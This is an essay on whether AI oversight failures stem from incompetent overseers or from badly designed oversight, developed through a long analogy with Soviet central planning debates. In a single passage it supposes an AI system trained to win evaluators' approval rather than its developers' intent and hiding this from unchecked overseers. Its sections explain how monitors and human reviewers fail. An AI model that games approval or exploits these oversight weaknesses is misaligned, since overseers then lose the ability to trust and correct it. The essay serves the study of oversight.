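# Whether failures of AI oversight come from poor overseers or from poorly designed oversight

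## What it means to blame the overseers or the design

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking what an AI system does and correcting it, during training, testing or use. People do much of this work, and AI systems do some of it. When harmful or mistaken behaviour gets past the overseers, they may not have been good enough, because they lacked knowledge, paid too little attention or misjudged what they saw. Alternatively, the design of the oversight may have given them so little information, time or authority that nobody else in their position would have done better. If a company replaces its reviewers when the problem is what they get to see, the new reviewers will fail in the same way.

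Economists and historians have debated the same question about the Soviet Union. *The Political Economy of Stalinism* (Gregory, 2004) borrows its framing from a 2001 conference paper by the economist Joseph Berliner, who asked whether the Soviet economy failed because of a bad jockey (its leaders) or a bad horse (central planning). The economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, who attacked socialist planning between the 1920s and the 1940s, blamed the system. They argued that without markets, even dedicated managers could not know what was scarce. Defenders of planning have blamed the leaders, arguing that inept policies and incompetent administrators ruined a workable system that would have succeeded if someone other than Stalin had won the power struggle of the 1920s.

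In the AI version of this analogy, the overseers are the jockey and the design of the oversight is the horse. The AI system, which could be mistaken for the horse, is closer to the factory manager whose work the planners were trying to check.

### Overseers and the agents they oversee

At the top of the Soviet hierarchy, the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, worked closely with the Council of People's Commissars, the highest body of the state. The State Planning Commission, or Gosplan, did most of the planning. Industrial ministries were responsible for production and managed the enterprises. Almost everyone between the Politburo and the factory floor therefore both oversaw others and was overseen. A minister, for example, checked his enterprises and had to account to the leadership for their results.

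AI oversight happens in stages. In training, human evaluators rate a system's outputs, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts the system to favour outputs they rate highly. Before release, testers attack the system to find its faults (red-teaming). In use, people or automated monitors watch for anomalies and intervene. After an incident, someone has to work out what happened and make changes. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, would count only some of these stages as oversight, because they reserve the word "control" for limits that developers set in advance or operators enforce in real time. The wider definition suits a search for the causes of failure, because a check can fail at any of these stages.

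Overseers in different roles also see different things. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish among a radiologist who corrects a single AI-written report, a developer who watches for declining performance over many cases, and a compliance officer who can order retraining. Unfair treatment of a group may show up only across many cases, in which case a hospital that hired a better radiologist to correct individual reports could still miss it.

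Sorting oversight failures requires two terms, competence and structure. Competence is the knowledge, skill, attention and judgement that an overseer brings to the post. Structure is the incentives, information flows, authority, workload and rules that stay when the overseer leaves.

Economists call the difficulty common to both settings a principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, needs another, the agent, to act for it, but the agent knows more about the job and has different aims. Gregory applies the idea to Stalin's government. The dictator could not decide everything himself, so he delegated. His subordinates knew their own factories and regions better than he did, and fear of his anger gave them reason to report good news and conceal the rest. Socialist theorists predicted that a "new Soviet man" would emerge who put society's interests above his own. The gap in knowledge would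 then have mattered much less, because an agent who shared the principal's aims would have used that knowledge to pursue them.

An AI system can fill the agent's role without having wishes in the human sense, if training has fitted it to something other than what its developers intended, such as the approval of evaluators, and they cannot fully check its work. The overseer is also an agent. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs. A reviewer working under such a target has his own reason to approve outputs without checking them carefully. He may look lazy, but anyone who replaced him would face the same target.

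### The substitution test

To judge whether a person or their circumstances are to blame for an error, accident investigators can imagine replacing that person with someone in the same line of work who has comparable qualifications and experience. They then ask whether the substitute would probably have acted differently, given how events unfolded and how they looked at the time. Neil Johnston, a human factors specialist and training captain at Aer Lingus, proposed this test in 1995, according to SKYbrary's guidance page *Consequences 7*. He held that if the substitute probably would not have acted differently, blaming the person only obscures the system's deficiencies. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1997) recommends the test as a guideline for deciding when blame is fair. In a variant, investigators ask real colleagues whether they could be sure of not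 making the same mistake.

An oversight failure is one of competence if a better, attainable overseer would have succeeded under the same design, and structural if no attainable overseer would have.

This differs from Johnston's version, in which the substitute is a peer. Suppose every reviewer at a company would miss a certain kind of security flaw, but a month's training would teach them to spot it. Johnston's test clears the reviewer who was on duty, and rightly, since it is a test for blame. But the failure is still one of competence, because the company could have had better overseers. If the substitute would have done better, Reason's decision tree leads to a further question about training, selection and inexperience, and if these explain the error, he attributes it to the system. A later version of his chart, the Finnish transport agency Traficom's *Decision making chart*, explicitly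 measures such shortcomings against the peer group. An overseer can therefore be incompetent because hiring and training were badly designed.

The result of the test depends on which overseers count as "attainable". Almost any failure would count as one of competence if a company had enough money to staff every monitoring desk with leading researchers, and as structural if the pool of candidates were narrow enough. Whoever applies the test therefore has to set the pool and the budget beforehand. For AI the pool also keeps changing, because AI systems themselves serve as overseers and every new model could be used as one.

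Adding a second reviewer is a rough but easy way to test whether the fault lies with the overseer or the design. Manheim and Homewood observe that further review helps where reviewers are merely fallible, but not where they lack the understanding to recognise a given type of failure. If each reviewer independently misses 60% of errors, two reviewers together miss 36% and five miss about 8%. If they all miss the same 60%, extra reviewers catch nothing more. Shared misses therefore suggest a cause common to all the reviewers. That cause may be the display they use, but it may also be a gap in their training, so shared misses don't prove that the cause is structural.

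Gregory's book contains a substitution claim of this kind about Stalin. One of the four models of dictatorship he considers is Mancur Olson's "stationary bandit", a ruler who expects to stay in power and so promotes growth in his own interest. On this model, anyone in Stalin's place would have pursued the growth-maximising policies of the 1930s. Yet Gregory also thinks that the Soviet Union would clearly have been better off without Stalin. Both can be true, because a different leader might have chosen the same investment rates and killed far fewer people. The jockey-or-horse question therefore has to be asked about a particular failure, and the answer may differ between failures of the same regime.

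### When both causes are at work

Invented figures help show why there is sometimes no single answer to whether the overseer or the design is to blame. Suppose an AI system produces 100 harmful outputs in a month. The table gives the share the overseer catches under four conditions.

| | Present design | Better design |
|---|---|---|
| Present overseer | 40% | 80% |
| Better overseer | 45% | 95% |

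A better overseer adds 5 percentage points under the present design and 15 under the better one. A better design adds 40 points with the present overseer and 50 with the better one. The difference is 10 points in both cases. This is the interaction, the extra gain from making both changes beyond the sum of their separate gains. The full gain of 55 points consists of 5 from the overseer, 40 from the design and 10 that require both.

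How much of the gain is due to each cause depends on the order of the changes. If the company replaces the overseer first, the new overseer adds 5 points and the new design then adds 50. If it changes the design first, the design adds 40 and the overseer then adds 15. Averaging the two orders gives 10 points for the overseer and 45 for the design, but these averages don't show how much either change would add alone. A manager who can afford only one change needs the first-step figures, 5 for the overseer and 40 for the design, and on those figures should start with the design unless it costs more than eight times as much.

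Taken one by one, the failures sort themselves differently. At present 60 of the 100 harmful outputs get through. Assume that the better overseer is the best attainable, and that neither change loses any catches that the overseer already makes. By the definition above, 5 of the 60 misses are then failures of competence and 55 are structural. But the structural group is a mixed one:

- Between 35 and 40 are outputs that the present overseer would catch under the better design.
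- Between 10 and 15 escape unless both the overseer and the design improve.
- The last 5 escape even then.

The ranges arise because the better design might have caught some of the 5 failures of competence anyway, and the totals do not show how many. For the outputs that need both changes, the overseer's critics are right that more skill was necessary, and the overseer's defenders are right that skill alone would not have been enough.

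The table also rests on the assumption that one can change the design without changing the overseer. This assumption often fails because a design may select its overseers. Hayek argued that unscrupulous people rise in a command system because allocating resources by order means taking from some to give to others, which requires coercion. The economist Frank Knight, whom Gregory quotes, thought that people who dislike power were about as likely to end up in charge of planning as a tender-hearted person was to become whipping-master on a slave plantation. As evidence, Gregory cites Stalin's ally Kliment Voroshilov, who said he feared the opposition leader Nikolai Bukharin for being soft-hearted. The remark is good evidence of what the Bolshevik leadership valued but weaker evidence about planning itself, because Lenin had built the party to seize and hold power by any means before it had an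 economy to plan.

A design may also make its overseers worse at their job over time. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. When a system works reliably for long periods, it is even rational to attend to something else, which leads to what psychologists call learned carelessness. Overseers' skills may decline as well. Conversely, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that satisfying work may encourage the right intentions, though designers cannot keep out everyone with a conflicting interest.

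This complicates the substitution test, because the result depends on when the substitute arrives. A fresh reviewer who takes over on the morning of the failure may catch what the tired one missed, but the same reviewer, appointed a year earlier, might by then be just as inattentive. The first comparison makes the failure look like a problem of competence and the second like a problem of structure, although the people and the failure are the same. The second comparison is more useful for deciding how to run the post from now on.

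### Telling good eyesight from suspicion

An overseer can catch more errors by getting better at telling them from correct outputs, or simply by rejecting more of everything, and the catch rate alone doesn't distinguish the two. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, measures them separately. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to study how people detect errors and unfairness in AI outputs.

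Call it a hit when the overseer rejects a flawed output, and a false alarm when the overseer rejects a sound one. In the basic model, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies to people working with automated aids, every output makes an impression of greater or lesser suspiciousness. Sound outputs scatter around one average and flawed outputs around a higher one, both in normal curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

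d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 69% about 0.5, 31% about −0.5 and 7% about −1.5. The criterion, c, is the amount of suspicion an overseer needs before raising an alarm, and it equals minus half the sum of the same two z values.

An overseer with 69% hits and 31% false alarms has a d′ of 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. Another with 31% hits and 7% false alarms has a d′ of −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1, so the two tell good work from bad equally well. The second catches less than half as many errors only because their criterion is higher, at about 1 rather than 0, so more training in recognising errors would be poorly suited to closing this gap.

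Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, can favour an overseer who misses most of the flaws. Suppose that 50 outputs in 1,000 are flawed. The first overseer catches about 35 of them, wrongly rejects about 295 sound outputs, and is right 69% of the time. The second catches about 15, wrongly rejects about 67, and is right 90% of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) raises the same problem for overseers that are themselves large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. A long display of reasoning might make errors harder to see, which would lower d′, or make the overseer more doubtful, which would move the criterion. A single accuracy score cannot separate these effects. For human users, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual measures of performance and reliance overlook whether an interface has shifted the threshold for accepting evidence.

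Incentives directly affect the criterion. An overseer who wants to minimise expected loss should reject an output once the evidence favours a flaw by more than a certain ratio. That ratio is the number of sound outputs for every flawed one, multiplied by the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss. With 50 flaws in 1,000 outputs, there are 19 sound outputs for every flawed one. The first overseer's behaviour is then the best possible if a miss causes 19 times the loss of a false alarm, and the second's if it causes about seven times the loss. If the two losses are equal, an overseer with a d′ of 1 minimises expected loss by catching fewer than one flaw in a hundred. These are the overseer's own losses, and the overseer may bear little of the harm from a miss. In a mild real-world example that Sterz and colleagues describe, overseers who must file a report whenever they override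 a system may let an output stand because they doubt they could justify the override.

Neither sensitivity (d′) nor the criterion separates the overseer's competence from the structure of the oversight. Langer and colleagues expect features of the task, the system and the person to affect both measures. A timid overseer may need more evidence than a bold one to call an output flawed, even under identical incentives. Sensitivity also depends on what the overseer is shown. If a flawed output and a sound one look the same on the screen, d′ is zero however skilled the overseer is.

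Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring into three steps, which makes it easier to trace a failure to the overseer or the design. The relevant cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. Availability is almost entirely structural, since it depends on logs, alerts and delays. Noticing depends on the interface and the time allowed as well as on attention and training. Interpretation depends on experience, but also on whether the organisation has defined what counts as a problem and whether overseers learn how their past decisions turned out. When the problem is unfairness, Langer and colleagues point out, someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can tell a hit from a false alarm. Differences in d′ between overseers are evidence about competence only if the overseers see the same material under the same conditions. If the same overseer's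 d′ changes with a different display, that is evidence about structure.

### What an effective overseer needs

An overseer who detects an error may still be unable to do anything about it. Sterz and colleagues give four conditions that they consider jointly necessary and sufficient for effective oversight. The overseer needs causal power, which a broken stop button does not provide. The overseer also needs epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. The third condition is self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it through, which severe lack of sleep can remove. Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, and a job can create conflicting ones, as when a hiring manager must both guard against unfair rankings and invite only the best-looking candidates.

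Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list because they think it only makes the conditions easier to meet. A competent person is more likely to gain the necessary knowledge, stay attentive and use the available powers well. They concede that someone without competence will probably not be effective, but competence cannot fix a broken stop button. They also treat the first three conditions as the conditions of moral responsibility, so on their account an overseer without real power or adequate information is not responsible for the harm. Johnston holds a similar view of blame but argues for it quite differently.

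Their list groups sixteen helps and hindrances under technical design, the individual and the environment. Exhaustion, motivation and automation bias (the habit of relying on a machine's answer instead of searching for information oneself) appear under the individual. This grouping is reasonable for describing an overseer's state on a given day, but it can mislead readers about causes. If the shifts are so long that every new recruit is exhausted within weeks, replacing an exhausted reviewer changes very little, so by the substitution test the cause is the rota.

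## Theoretical arguments about ideal planners

Some critics of central planning have applied the substitution test in its most extreme form. They imagine a planner who is honest, tireless, brilliant and devoted to the public good, and try to show that even this planner would fail. If they are right, the failure comes from the structure of central planning rather than from the planner.

### Calculation without prices

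*Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (Mises, 1920) began the debate. Mises imagined a socialist society that has money and shops for consumer goods, but where the state owns all the machines, land and raw materials. Nobody trades these, so they have no prices. Mises argued that without those prices, a planner cannot find the best way to combine them.

Suppose a planner knows two ways to make 1,000 coats. One takes 10 tons of coal and 500 hours of work, and the other takes 4 tons and 700 hours. Neither method uses less of everything, so engineering knowledge doesn't settle the choice. If a ton of coal is worth 20 hours of work elsewhere in the economy, the first method uses the equivalent of 700 hours and the second 780. If a ton is worth 50 hours, the first uses the equivalent of 1,000 hours and the second 900. The planner needs to know what coal is worth in all its other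 uses, and each of those uses poses the same problem.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, accepted that planners need prices but denied that those prices must come from trade between owners. A planning board could announce a price for every material and machine. It would instruct managers to treat these prices as fixed, choose the cheapest method, and expand production until the last unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would then raise the price of anything that ran short and lower the price of anything that piled up. It could reach workable prices through this trial and error without knowing how any of the goods were made.

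Lange's scheme answers Mises in theory, but Hayek objected in 1940 that a board would change its prices too slowly and could hardly list prices for machines that customers order individually. The scheme also relies on managers to follow the rule about the last unit. The rule is right, but the board has no obvious way to check compliance, because the manager is often the only person who knows what that unit cost.

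### Two readings of Hayek

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, moved the argument from prices to knowledge. He argued that nobody has all the facts about resources, techniques and preferences, though he conceded that if one mind did, finding the best plan would be a matter of pure logic. One person knows that a certain machine is standing idle, another that a warehouse has surplus stock, and a third that a cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Such knowledge goes out of date quickly. Statisticians who try to collect it have to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be crucial to a particular decision. Hayek concluded that decisions that depend on such knowledge have to be left to the "man on the spot".

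The man on the spot also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought he could learn most of it from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell, who defend planning, think this example proves less than Hayek supposed. They point out in *Information and Economics* (1997) that a manufacturer deciding whether to redesign a product needs to know whether the price will stay high. A miners' strike and the exhaustion of the mines may raise the price by the same amount, but they call for different responses.

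Hayek's argument can be read in two ways, with different implications for whether a better planner could succeed. On the first reading, the necessary knowledge exists but is too scattered and plentiful for a central body to collect and process. That limit depends on technology. Cockshott and Cottrell note that American Airlines centralised the kind of knowledge from which Hayek's shippers earned their living when it built its computerised booking system, SABRE. They also reject the image of planning as the work of a single mind, since planning offices keep information in records and divide the work among many people. They grant that some knowledge is too local to centralise, such as which worker in a factory is fastest, but see no reason why the factory could not use it to carry out a central plan.

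On the second reading, some of the knowledge does not exist until people trade, compete and try things out. A tailor who is about to lose his shop may find a way to cut more coats from a roll of cloth. If he had no shop to lose, he might never look, and a planner's computer, however fast, would have nothing to collect. *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014) makes the strongest version of this claim, that without private ownership of the means of production and freedom of enterprise, people cannot create the information that coordinates a society.

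Hayek's 1945 essay better supports the first reading. He wrote mainly about knowledge "initially dispersed" among individuals, which implies that somebody already has it. He came closer to the second reading when he described managers' constant struggle to keep costs down, but he developed it fully only in later work on competition as a way of discovering things.

### How much computing a plan would take

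The statistician Cosma Shalizi attempted a calculation for the first reading in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). He began with linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich pioneered to find the most valuable mix of outputs that a given stock of resources can produce. With the best general methods, the number of arithmetic steps grows roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of quantities the planner must choose. Planning for a thousand times as many quantities therefore takes about 30 billion times as long.

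The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi assumed, generously, that a desktop computer could solve a planning problem of that size in one second. But a plan must also specify places, because a coat in Smolensk is no use to a customer in Moscow. With a thousand locations, the problem has 12 billion quantities, and the same computer would take about a thousand years. Accepting a rougher answer saves little time. Lange's board would set only the prices and leave the rest to managers, but computing the best prices is as hard as computing the best plan.

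The thousand-year estimate assumes a single desktop computer. In the comments on *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, a reader calculated that a supercomputer fifty thousand times faster would finish in about a week. Shalizi replied that using many processors easily speeds up such a calculation only if the problem has a special structure, which he saw no reason to expect of an economy. He also thought that assuming the problem was a thousand times larger might be far too low. If it were a million times larger, the work would grow by a factor of 10^21.

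Cockshott and Cottrell had proposed a much cheaper method long before Shalizi wrote. Their planners start from a list of final goods that the economy should deliver and work back to the total output of each industry. Suppose society wants 100 tons of coal and 100 tons of steel for final use. Each ton of steel takes half a ton of coal to make, and each ton of coal takes a tenth of a ton of steel. The total outputs must satisfy:

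steel = 100 + 0.1 × coal

coal = 100 + 0.5 × steel

The planner starts with a guess of 100 tons of each and puts it into the right-hand sides of the equations, which gives 110 tons of steel and 150 of coal. A second round gives 115 and 155, a third gives 115.5 and 157.5, and the figures soon settle at about 115.8 and 157.9. Since most goods need only a few direct inputs, the time each round takes grows roughly in proportion to the number of goods, so a round is short even for a whole economy.

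Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, accepted the arithmetic but said it solved a different problem. The method assumes that planners have already decided how much of everything to make and settled on one way to make it. It therefore leaves out Mises's original difficulty, the choice between the two ways of making coats. Shalizi compared the method to adding up the resources needed for an existing plan. Cockshott has since also proposed faster methods for the fuller problem.

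Estimates of this kind depend on the algorithm. In a similar dispute, the economist Lucas Engelhardt calculated that a group of supercomputers would take 10^19 years to allocate 80,000 goods among 6 billion consumers. In *Critique of Engelhardt on planning*, Cottrell (2021) wrote a simpler procedure, timed it on a desktop computer, and estimated that a supercomputer could solve the same problem in about five minutes. Both calculations assume that the planners know how much satisfaction every consumer gets from every good, which Cottrell himself calls absurd. If planners with that knowledge could finish in minutes, computing time is not the main obstacle.

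Shalizi agrees that the computational difficulty of planning is one of "scale, not principle". He is more pessimistic about setting the plan's goals and getting accurate data. The planner has to give every product a weight, so that the computer can calculate how many towels are worth giving up for another nappy, but no one has real preferences over millions of products. A dictator would have to make up most of the weights or leave them to officials, who would settle them by negotiation and favouritism. Voters could at best choose between summaries of plans. The planner also needs accurate data, and people will lie about what they have and what they can do.

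### What a faster computer would leave unsolved

The second reading of Hayek is harder to test, because nobody can count discoveries that people failed to make. Its strongest form is probably false. Shalizi observes that American governments directed the development of satellite navigation and created much of the early demand for microelectronics, and neither began with an entrepreneur looking for a gap in the market. People also make discoveries out of curiosity or for prestige.

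A weaker version of the argument survives. Even Cockshott and Cottrell acknowledge that many people cannot plan their Christmas shopping, because they learn what they want only when they see the goods and the prices. The planners they propose would therefore watch what sells and adjust the targets. This is sensible for goods already in the shops, but it keeps a market for consumer goods and helps less with products that nobody has made yet.

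Markets also have trouble with products that do not exist yet, because, as JW Mason pointed out in the comments on Shalizi's essay, such products have no prices. Mason compared the bankers and venture capitalists who decide which new ideas to fund under capitalism to Gosplan. The comparison is fair to a point, since a venture capitalist has no better data about the future than a state planner. But an inventor who fails to convince one investor can try another, which is impossible when there is only one planning board. Better planners could not remove this limit, because it comes from having a single board.

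### The ratchet effect

Apart from the question of what the planner can know, some arguments concern what the planner's subordinates will do. Cockshott and Cottrell deliberately leave incentives aside in their reply to Hayek, and Shalizi sees no good mathematical remedy for lying. Another commenter on his essay, the economist David Childers, replied that economists have a partial remedy in mechanism design, the study of rules under which self-interested people find it worthwhile to reveal what they know. Such rules usually require the planner to give up part of the ideal result to give people a reason to be honest. Childers added that the difficulty also arises outside planning, since no set of rules can guarantee that a buyer and a seller who don't know each other's valuations will make every worthwhile trade.

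A planner can also weaken incentives by learning from good results. Martin Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) models a manager who earns a bonus for every unit produced above target. Next year's target rises by a share, λ, of this year's overfulfilment, so the manager puts in less effort, which is known as the ratchet effect.

Take λ = 0.5 and follow one extra unit. It earns the manager one bonus this year. Next year's target is half a unit higher than it would have been, so if output is otherwise unchanged the manager loses half a bonus. The year after, the target is still a quarter of a unit higher, then an eighth, and so on. Suppose the manager values a bonus next year at 0.9 of one today (this is the discount factor, δ). The losses then count as 0.45, 0.20, 0.09 and so on, and their sum is:

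δλ / (1 − δ(1 − λ)) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

The manager keeps only 18% of the apparent reward, so the planner would have to pay five and a half times as much to give the same incentive as a bonus without a ratchet.

Patience makes the problem worse. A manager who values next year's bonus half as much as this year's loses a third of the reward, and one who values them equally loses all of it. A manager who expects to leave after this year keeps the full incentive to work hard. The far-sighted manager, whom most employers would prefer, therefore has the least reason to exceed the target.

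Even a conscientious planner can end up with a ratchet. Weitzman took the planner's rule as given, and a planner who never raised targets would avoid the problem. But a planner who learns that a factory can produce more has a good reason to ask for more, and managers know it. A promise to ignore the information is hard to believe because breaking it would serve the public. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, by Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole (1985), studies this version, in which the planner revises the incentives after seeing the results. The ratchet arises there because the planner doesn't know the factory's true capacity and can't commit to future incentives.

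### The soft budget constraint

Commitment also matters when a project goes wrong. The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for the position of socialist enterprises that expected the state to cover their losses. He traced it largely to the state's paternal attitude towards its firms, which a sterner government might drop. In *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin (1995) showed that a soft budget constraint can arise even when the funder wants only the best return.

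Suppose a project has already cost 1, needs 1 more, and will then return 1.4. The planner should finish it, because the first 1 is gone either way and spending the second brings in 1.4. The economy then loses 0.6 overall, instead of the 1 it would lose if the planner abandoned the project. Yet the project should never have been started, and a manager who knew this from the beginning could propose it anyway, confident that a rational planner would pay for both stages.

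If the planner cannot tell good projects from bad ones in advance, good projects may go unfunded too. Suppose a good project costs 1 and returns 1.5, for a gain of 0.5. If more than about 45% of proposals are bad, the planner loses on average by funding proposals and would do better to fund nothing. The planner's good judgement at the second stage encourages managers to propose bad projects. They would stop if the planner were known to cancel every late project, so a stubborn or bad-tempered planner who did this might get better results.

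Dewatripont and Maskin argued that splitting funding among lenders can make them tough enough to stop funding bad projects. A first lender who has run out of money must bring in a second and share the proceeds, so the first has less reason to supervise the project closely. If the return falls from 1.4 to 0.9 as a result, nobody will pay the second instalment. Managers can foresee this and hold back their bad projects. However, splitting the funding may also stop slow projects that would have been worth finishing.

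A planner who could recognise bad projects on sight would avoid the soft budget constraint. Without that ability, even a rational and well-meaning planner is subject to it.

### Testing motives and knowledge separately

Peter Boettke and Peter Leeson turned this way of arguing into a general method in *Liberalism, Socialism, and Robust Political Economy* (2004), and Leeson and Robert Subrick developed it in *Robust Political Economy* (2006). They call a system robust if it still produces good results when conditions are far from ideal. To test a system, an economist first assumes that everyone has perfect motives and asks whether it can cope with limited knowledge, then assumes full knowledge and asks whether it can cope with selfish people. Boettke and Leeson conclude that socialism fails even with benevolent planners, because Mises's and Hayek's objections still apply, while a liberal order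 based on private property does well on both tests.

The method is useful because it stops each side from choosing convenient assumptions. A defender of planning cannot answer an objection about knowledge by promising better people. But the method can miss failures that need both faults at once, such as the ratchet. Managers who cared only about the public would report their true capacity, so the planner's ignorance would do little harm. If the planner already knew the capacity, selfish managers would have nothing to hide. A system could therefore pass both tests and still suffer losses when selfish managers know more than the planner. The verdict also depends on testing planning and markets in the same way. Markets do badly under some unfavourable assumptions, such as large fixed costs, which encourage monopoly.

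### Whether the system chooses bad leaders

All these arguments assume that the planner has good motives. Hayek thought that a planned society would rarely have such a planner. In "Why the Worst Get on Top", a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he added to his point about coercion by describing how a would-be dictator gathers support. He argued that educated people tend to disagree, so a large and united following has to form around simpler, cruder tastes. The leader can enlarge it with people who have no firm convictions and accept whatever they hear often enough. The leader also needs an enemy, because people agree more easily on whom they hate than on what they want to build.

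If Hayek is right, central planning itself brings bad leaders to power, and replacing one would only make room for another of the same kind. But his account of how a leader gains a following depends little on planning. A demagogue in a market economy can also gain followers through repetition and appeals to crude tastes and hatred, so the argument may explain the rise of dictators in general. A second objection comes from Britain, where the Labour government elected in 1945 nationalised the coal mines and the railways and kept many wartime controls, then left office after losing the election of 1951. Hayek replied in 1956 that extensive state control changes a people's character over a generation or two, so six years was too short a time to show the effect. Britain also never had a full command economy. The case therefore counts against the idea that any large step towards planning brings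 the worst people to power, but it leaves open what Soviet-style planning would do to a country with free elections.

### From a limit to a loss

Anyone who accepts the assumptions of a sound argument about ideal planners must accept that its limit applies to every planner, including ones nobody has encountered. A list of failed planners could not establish that. But the size of the loss depends on facts that Weitzman's reasoning doesn't settle, such as how much the target rises after overfulfilment. In the ratchet example, the manager loses 82% of the bonus if next year's target rises by half of the overfulfilment, and 47% if it rises by a tenth.

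Mises's 1920 argument contains no figures, and read as a forecast of early collapse it would have been wrong. Gregory notes that the Soviet system lasted more than sixty years. Mises later explained that Soviet planners could still consult prices in the capitalist countries around them. That may well be part of why the system lasted, but it also means that planners with foreign prices could do some of the calculation he had thought impossible.

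## The historical record of Soviet planning

Two economists have drawn nearly opposite lessons from Soviet history. Gregory blames the planning system. Robert Allen (2001), in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, argues that the system performed well until about 1970 and that its leaders then ruined its record by putting enormous sums into the wrong investments. They disagree partly because they use different evidence from different periods. Gregory works mainly from government documents of the 1930s and 1940s, while Allen works from statistics and bases his case against the leaders on the years from 1965 to 1985.

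### What the archives contain

During the Cold War, Western scholars had to study the Soviet economy through a controlled press, official statistics and interviews with emigrants. In the 1990s they gained access to the state and party archives. Soviet officials had run the economy by written decree and rarely threw a document away, so the files hold Stalin's letters to his deputies, orders for executions, and thousands of investigations into party members who stole money or took bribes. The files have gaps because Stalin made many of the most important decisions in his private study without recording them. Gregory covers only the first two and a half decades of the planned economy. For the 1970s and 1980s, historians depend more on memoirs and interviews.

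Gregory uses the documents to compare four models of the dictator who ran the economy. The "scientific planner" of official Soviet literature sets general goals and leaves the rest to experts. Olson's stationary bandit wants growth for his own benefit. The selfish dictator wants power above all and hands out money and posts to buy loyalty, even when this harms the economy. The referee is too weak to impose a policy and divides resources among powerful ministries and regions.

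How far the planning system was at fault depends partly on what kind of ruler ran it. A scientific planner or a stationary bandit wants a productive economy, so his aims can't explain why the economy does badly. Under a selfish dictator or a referee, poor results could come from the ruler's aims or weakness even if planning itself were workable.

Gregory (2003), in *Bergson's Basic Hypothesis and the Soviet Archives*, concludes that Stalin was mostly a stationary bandit. Stalin fought his allies when they put their departments first. He accused Sergo Ordzhonikidze, the minister of heavy industry, of making the working class pay for his inadequacy with its foreign currency, and he berated the trade minister for wanting his own grain reserve. Gregory finds little sign that Stalin was a referee, but there are signs that he was a selfish dictator. In 1931 and 1932 he angrily ordered grain sent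 to hungry Georgia, his birthplace and firmest base of support, while people elsewhere who complained of hunger risked being treated as counter-revolutionaries.

Gregory admits that it is hard to tell the models apart using the documents. A bandit and a selfish dictator would both put trusted allies in charge of key industries, and a ruler who buys loyalty would either leave no record of it or describe it as sound economics. Gregory's findings about how the system worked are firmer than those about what Stalin wanted.

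One of those findings comes close to a substitution test, because it follows the same people as they change posts. Lazar Kaganovich, one of Stalin's closest deputies, recalled that he and Vyacheslav Molotov got on well when both worked in the party's Central Committee. They began to argue after Molotov became head of the government and Kaganovich became minister of transport. Kaganovich demanded more rails and investment, Gosplan refused, and Molotov sided with Gosplan. This is one man's memory, recorded long after Stalin's death, but it fits Gregory's wider finding that trusted people began to speak for narrow interests once they were responsible for a ministry's results.

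### Planning with poor information

According to Gregory's essay for the Hoover Institution, central agencies in the early 1950s drew up fewer than 10,000 planned indicators, while Soviet industry made more than 20 million products. (This exceeds the 12 million that Shalizi used for 1983, probably because counts depend on how finely one divides products.) The centre would set a national total for steel cable, for example, and leave ministries and their departments to work out which factory should deliver how much to whom.

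To match supply with demand, planners compiled "material balances", which compared the amount of a material available with the amount its users needed. In 1938 they prepared only 379 central balances. More staff or better calculating machines would have let them prepare more, but the figures would still have been unreliable, because producers concealed capacity to get easy targets and users exaggerated their needs to be sure of meeting their own targets.

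Suppose steelworks can make 100 tons and their customers need 90. If the steelworks report a capacity of 85 and the customers ask for 105, the planner sees a shortage of 20 tons when there is a surplus of 10. An experienced planner will know that both sides misreport. But some factories misreport more than others, and a planner who makes the same correction for all of them penalises the honest ones. After a few years, the honest factories have good reason to misreport too.

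Material balances took so much work that planners usually started from last year's plan and adjusted it slightly, a practice called "planning from the achieved level". This was one source of the ratchet effect, and it also discouraged new methods. In the 1980s, when a producer of welded materials wanted to use thinner metal, an official replied that he didn't care about new technology and that everything should remain the same. Thinner metal might have saved steel, but using it would have required reworking the balances.

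Even the dictator had less control than the term "central planning" suggests. In the archives, Gregory found only two figures that the leadership set consistently, the grain collections and the investment budget. It set the budget in current roubles, and nobody seems to have known how much construction those roubles bought. Many approved projects lacked the required cost estimates. When Gosplan, the finance ministry or the state bank tried to control costs, producers accused them of sabotaging vital state projects, and the accusation usually worked. These overseers knew what to ask but lacked the authority to insist on an answer, and more skilled accountants would have had the same difficulty.

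### Constant intervention

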